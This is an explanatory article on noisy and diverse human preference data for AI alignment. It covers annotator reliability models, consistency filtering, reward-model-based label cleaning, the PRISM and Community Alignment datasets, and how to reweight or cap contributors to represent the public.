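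The older Crowd-BT model, from 2013, assumes that people sometimes follow the scores and sometimes reverse them. It suits someone who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs and therefore picks even an obviously better response only 90% of the time. In the newer model, low reliability matters mostly on close calls. A person with a reliability of 0.5 still picks the better response 98% of the time when the scores differ by 8 points. This model suits people who read everything but don't notice small differences.

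Shejole and colleagues tested several methods on two sets of comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two photos showed the older person. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Method | Photos | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
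| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

These are small gains. The photo project had already removed workers who failed check questions, so there was less carelessness left to correct. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over Crowd-BT was speed. It took about 7 seconds on the photos, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

The researchers tested the method by adding fake workers to the photo data. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some chose the opposite of what they should. When fake workers made up as much as 44% of the workforce, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model deteriorated badly, while BoRaEM and two closely related methods held up best.

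The photo workers made 61 comparisons each on average. In simulations, methods of this kind lost some accuracy when each person made few comparisons, because so few gave too little evidence to estimate anyone's reliability. These methods would therefore work poorly on Arena, where most people vote only a few times.

### How a minority can look like spam

When people judge which of two photographed people is older, only one answer is correct, but two readers can prefer different answers and both be right. Suppose 100 people compare a brief answer, A, with a detailed one, B, and 70 consistently prefer A while 30 consistently prefer B. If the developer removes everyone who disagrees with the majority, all the remaining votes are for A. A 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores. Unanimous votes correspond to no finite gap, so training would push A's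 score up as far as the other settings allow.

A reliability term can do even more damage. If the same two camps split over many pairs, the software will give the 30 people negative reliabilities, as it would for saboteurs, and count their votes for detailed answers as evidence in favour of brief ones. The votes alone don't show which camp is the saboteurs, because reversing every score and every reliability would fit the data equally well. The software needs an extra assumption, usually that most people mean well, which always favours the larger camp.

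Asking people the same question twice avoids this problem, because it compares each person only with themselves. Add 20 people who guess to the 100 in the example, and suppose that people with steady preferences change their answer 5% of the time. A developer could remove everyone who voted against the majority, or repeat ten pairs and remove anyone who changed more than two answers:

| | Steadily prefer A | Steadily prefer B | Guessing |
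|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| After removing dissenters | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| After removing inconsistent people | 69 | 30 | 1 |

Removing dissenters eliminates the whole minority but keeps the half of the guessers who happened to vote for A. Filtering with repeated questions removes nearly all the guessers and barely changes the split.

The repeat test misses people who follow a careless rule consistently, and it also penalises mild preferences. Someone who reads both answers each time but would pick A only 60% of the time makes the same choice twice in 52% of cases, barely more often than a guesser. A strict filter would therefore favour people with strong opinions over people who are nearly indifferent. Repeating pairs with a clear difference in quality would reduce this problem, as would giving inconsistent people less weight instead of none.

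### Ratings with no preference behind them

An annotator who answers inconsistently may not be careless. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no settled preference to measure. They divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to answer. A constructed preference is a view formed on the spot, so it depends on whatever caught the person's attention. A measurement artifact comes from misunderstanding the task or not reading the text. A genuine preference should stay much the same from one occasion to the next.

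They propose four tests for telling these types apart. A collector can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the responses, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Large swings in the answers to a repeated item suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

The researchers applied the repeat test to PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies on a scale of 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled view.

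The researchers ran the wording test on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Two requests asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. Across three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Some of these examples have other explanations. People in PRISM rated replies with a slider that showed no number, and in the opening turn they rated up to four replies side by side. A greeting might reasonably get a lower score next to a friendlier one. A person can also move every score up or down without changing which reply they like best, so unstable ratings don't necessarily mean unstable preference pairs. On the reactor requests, the average rating differed by 15 points, so quite a few people may have seen a difference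 in meaning that the researchers didn't.

The classification also depended on judgement. The researchers labelled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

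### What the consistency filter measured

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped. Average ratings differed by 13.2 points between the steadier and less steady halves of the annotators, but dropping the less steady half would move the overall average by only about half that much.

The bigger problem is how the researchers measured steadiness. PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so they grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio meant that the person gave similar ratings to requests on the same theme.

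But requests on one theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who gives a 10 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and a 95 to a request for methods looks less consistent on this measure than someone who gives a 95 to anything that mentions self-harm. This could also help explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, since ratings vary little when they are all near the top of the scale.

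The filter may therefore have removed some of the most discriminating annotators along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model. They answer the simpler objection, that people were just inattentive, by saying that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks.

They also found that age, income, politics, religion and personality explained almost none of the differences in steadiness, so filtering on steadiness probably wouldn't remove many more people from one of these groups than from another. But a collector also can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

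The proposal to repeat questions is sensible regardless of the filter's merits. The researchers recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would cost $250 on a $5,000 project.

### Cleaning existing datasets

Most published preference data has only one vote per pair and no repeats, so developers have tried using reward models to find the bad labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) did this with Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, using eight highly ranked reward models to score both responses in every pair. On 7% of the pairs, none of the eight agreed with the human choice, and on another 19% only one to three did.

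Some of these labels were obviously wrong. For example, when a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the response labeled better suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed, while the other suggested a dog bed and toys.

The researchers then asked three annotators to relabel 160 pairs and explain their choices. When all eight models and most of the annotators contradicted the original label, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. When the annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% were. In 94% of those disagreements, the question was a matter of taste, or the annotators had different ideas of what "helpful" or "harmless" meant or how good an answer had to be. The sample was small, but the difference was large. A label is therefore probably a mistake if all the models and most annotators contradict it, but disagreement among the annotators themselves is usually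 real.

A year later, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most dependable one removed a pair if more than half of six reward models disagreed with its label. Removing doubtful pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. On a safety dataset, removing them raised the finished model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing their labels cut it to 3.2.

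Reversing a label helps only if the annotator picked the wrong response. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee had flagged in one dataset. Many had prompts that were vague or missing information, so neither response was much good. Other flagged pairs had been labeled correctly, and reversing those labels created new mistakes.

The scores came from a seventh reward model, so they may partly reflect biases that reward models share. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o as a judge, and found significant agreement between its judgements and those of humans on a sample of results. But they didn't know which original labels were wrong, so they couldn't count how many good ones they had thrown away. If the six models all score the majority's preferred answers higher, this kind of cleaning will remove the minority's votes without anyone noticing.

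Other researchers keep the doubtful pairs and change the training method. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, adapt direct preference optimisation to allow for labels that may be reversed. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats pairs that divided the annotators the same as pairs on which they all agreed. The objection is fair, but treating disputed pairs as less reliable does not by itself teach the model what each side wants.

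### Recruiting people who disagree

Cleaning the data can't recover opinions that nobody collected. OpenAssistant took whoever turned up, and the people who answered its survey were mostly men. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose whom to recruit, hiring 1,500 people through Prolific at £9 an hour. Their samples for Britain and the United States matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They set separate quotas for 33 other countries because Europeans and North Americans, who make up most of Prolific's workforce, would otherwise have filled nearly all the places.

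Participants described themselves and their values, then talked to several of 21 language models about topics of their choice, including ones that divide their communities. The models' ranking depended on who was voting. One model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this was chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

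Kirk and colleagues also simulated choosing a single model for everyone. They drew small groups of participants, picked the model that each group rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. Larger groups generally made better choices. Groups of 100 men chose models that Americans as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative groups of 100. The choices of 100 white participants did slightly better on the national average than those of representative groups, but left non-white participants worse off.

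Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of coming first when an American participant saw it beside three others. A developer who trains one model on everyone's pooled votes should expect most people to prefer a different model at least some of the time.

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English and worked on the same website, and the group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

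### Giving people different answers to choose from

People with different preferences can't express them by voting if all the answers are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would prefer a secular one, but their votes can't show this difference if all four answers on the screen are secular.

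To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday questions. Some of the answers were written to reflect opposing values on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely on both scales. But 21 language models, answering the same questions in English, nearly always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. The range of their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

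Four answers sampled from the same model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, this rose to 60%. In training experiments with an AI judge standing in for people, models could learn any of the four values far better from these sets. The sets also worked better than answers from 21 different models, even though they came from one model.

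The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, which is several times PRISM's rate. They completed training and attention tests, and explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

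At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see whether their answers fall into consistent groups or vary at random. This makes the dataset unusually good for separating carelessness from disagreement. People's explanations also help, since someone who writes that they wanted a religious answer wasn't guessing.

However, Zhang and colleagues chose in advance which values the survey answers should vary on. Asking for "diverse values" may also produce a caricature of a religious or traditional answer, which people with those values might reject. The training experiments don't show whether they would, because the AI judge picked the answers.

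### Quotas, weights and caps

A quota fixes the mix of people before collection starts. It is the safest method, but it depends on finding enough people. Matched samples on Prolific were available only for Britain and the United States, needed at least 300 people each, and were still somewhat skewed.

Reweighting corrects the mix afterwards by multiplying each person's votes by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a fifth of the population is over 65, but only 20 of 1,000 contributors are. Each older contributor gets a weight of 10 and everyone else about 0.82. The average then reflects the right proportions, but it is much less precise. The effective number of people, calculated as for OpenAssistant's heavy contributors but with weights in place of messages, falls from 1,000 to 377. The 20 older contributors count as 200 people, so if they are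 unusually keen on computers for their age, the weights will magnify that. Where a language has a single contributor, as Zulu did in Aya, a larger weight only makes that person's opinion count for more.

A cap limits how much any one person contributes. If one enthusiast makes 5,000 comparisons and 100 other people make 50 each, the enthusiast supplies half the data. A cap of 200 reduces the enthusiast's share to 4% but discards 4,800 comparisons. A gentler option is to weight each person by the square root of their number of comparisons, which would give the enthusiast 9% of the total weight.

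Heavy contributors may also be the most experienced, and their reliability is the easiest to estimate. A developer could use all their votes to measure how careful they are, then apply the cap only in training. Like the median, though, a cap fails if people can open extra accounts.

Paying people for a set amount of work makes caps on individual contributions less necessary. In Community Alignment, people made a mean of 65 comparisons and a median of 67, so a few enthusiasts can't have dominated the total. By contrast, Anthropic-HH has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, according to Zhang and colleagues, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

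### Who counts as the public

Quotas and weights need a target population, and choosing one isn't a statistical question. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a workshop on public feedback at UC Berkeley, discusses the options.

Users' conversations show how people actually use a chatbot, but they leave out everyone who avoids it, and the two groups can hold very different views. Dai describes polling in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company might naturally match its sample to its user base, but that would leave out most of this negative opinion.

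Researchers can instead recruit study participants, which gives them more control over who answers and what they answer, but the setting is less natural. Dai points out that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. A sample can match the census on age, gender and ethnicity and still consist only of people willing to work for that rate. Adding more demographic quotas wouldn't correct this, because the people who turned the work down are missing from every group.

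A developer could also let anyone report problems in their own words, which may reveal problems that no survey designer thought to ask about. But like thumbs-up ratings, these reports come only from people who choose to respond, so the number of reports would be a poor guide to how common a problem is.

Even together, the three sources would miss some of the people a chatbot affects. For example, a landlord who asks a chatbot how to word an eviction notice can rate the answer, but the tenant never sees the conversation, so quotas and weights cannot add the tenant's opinion to the data.
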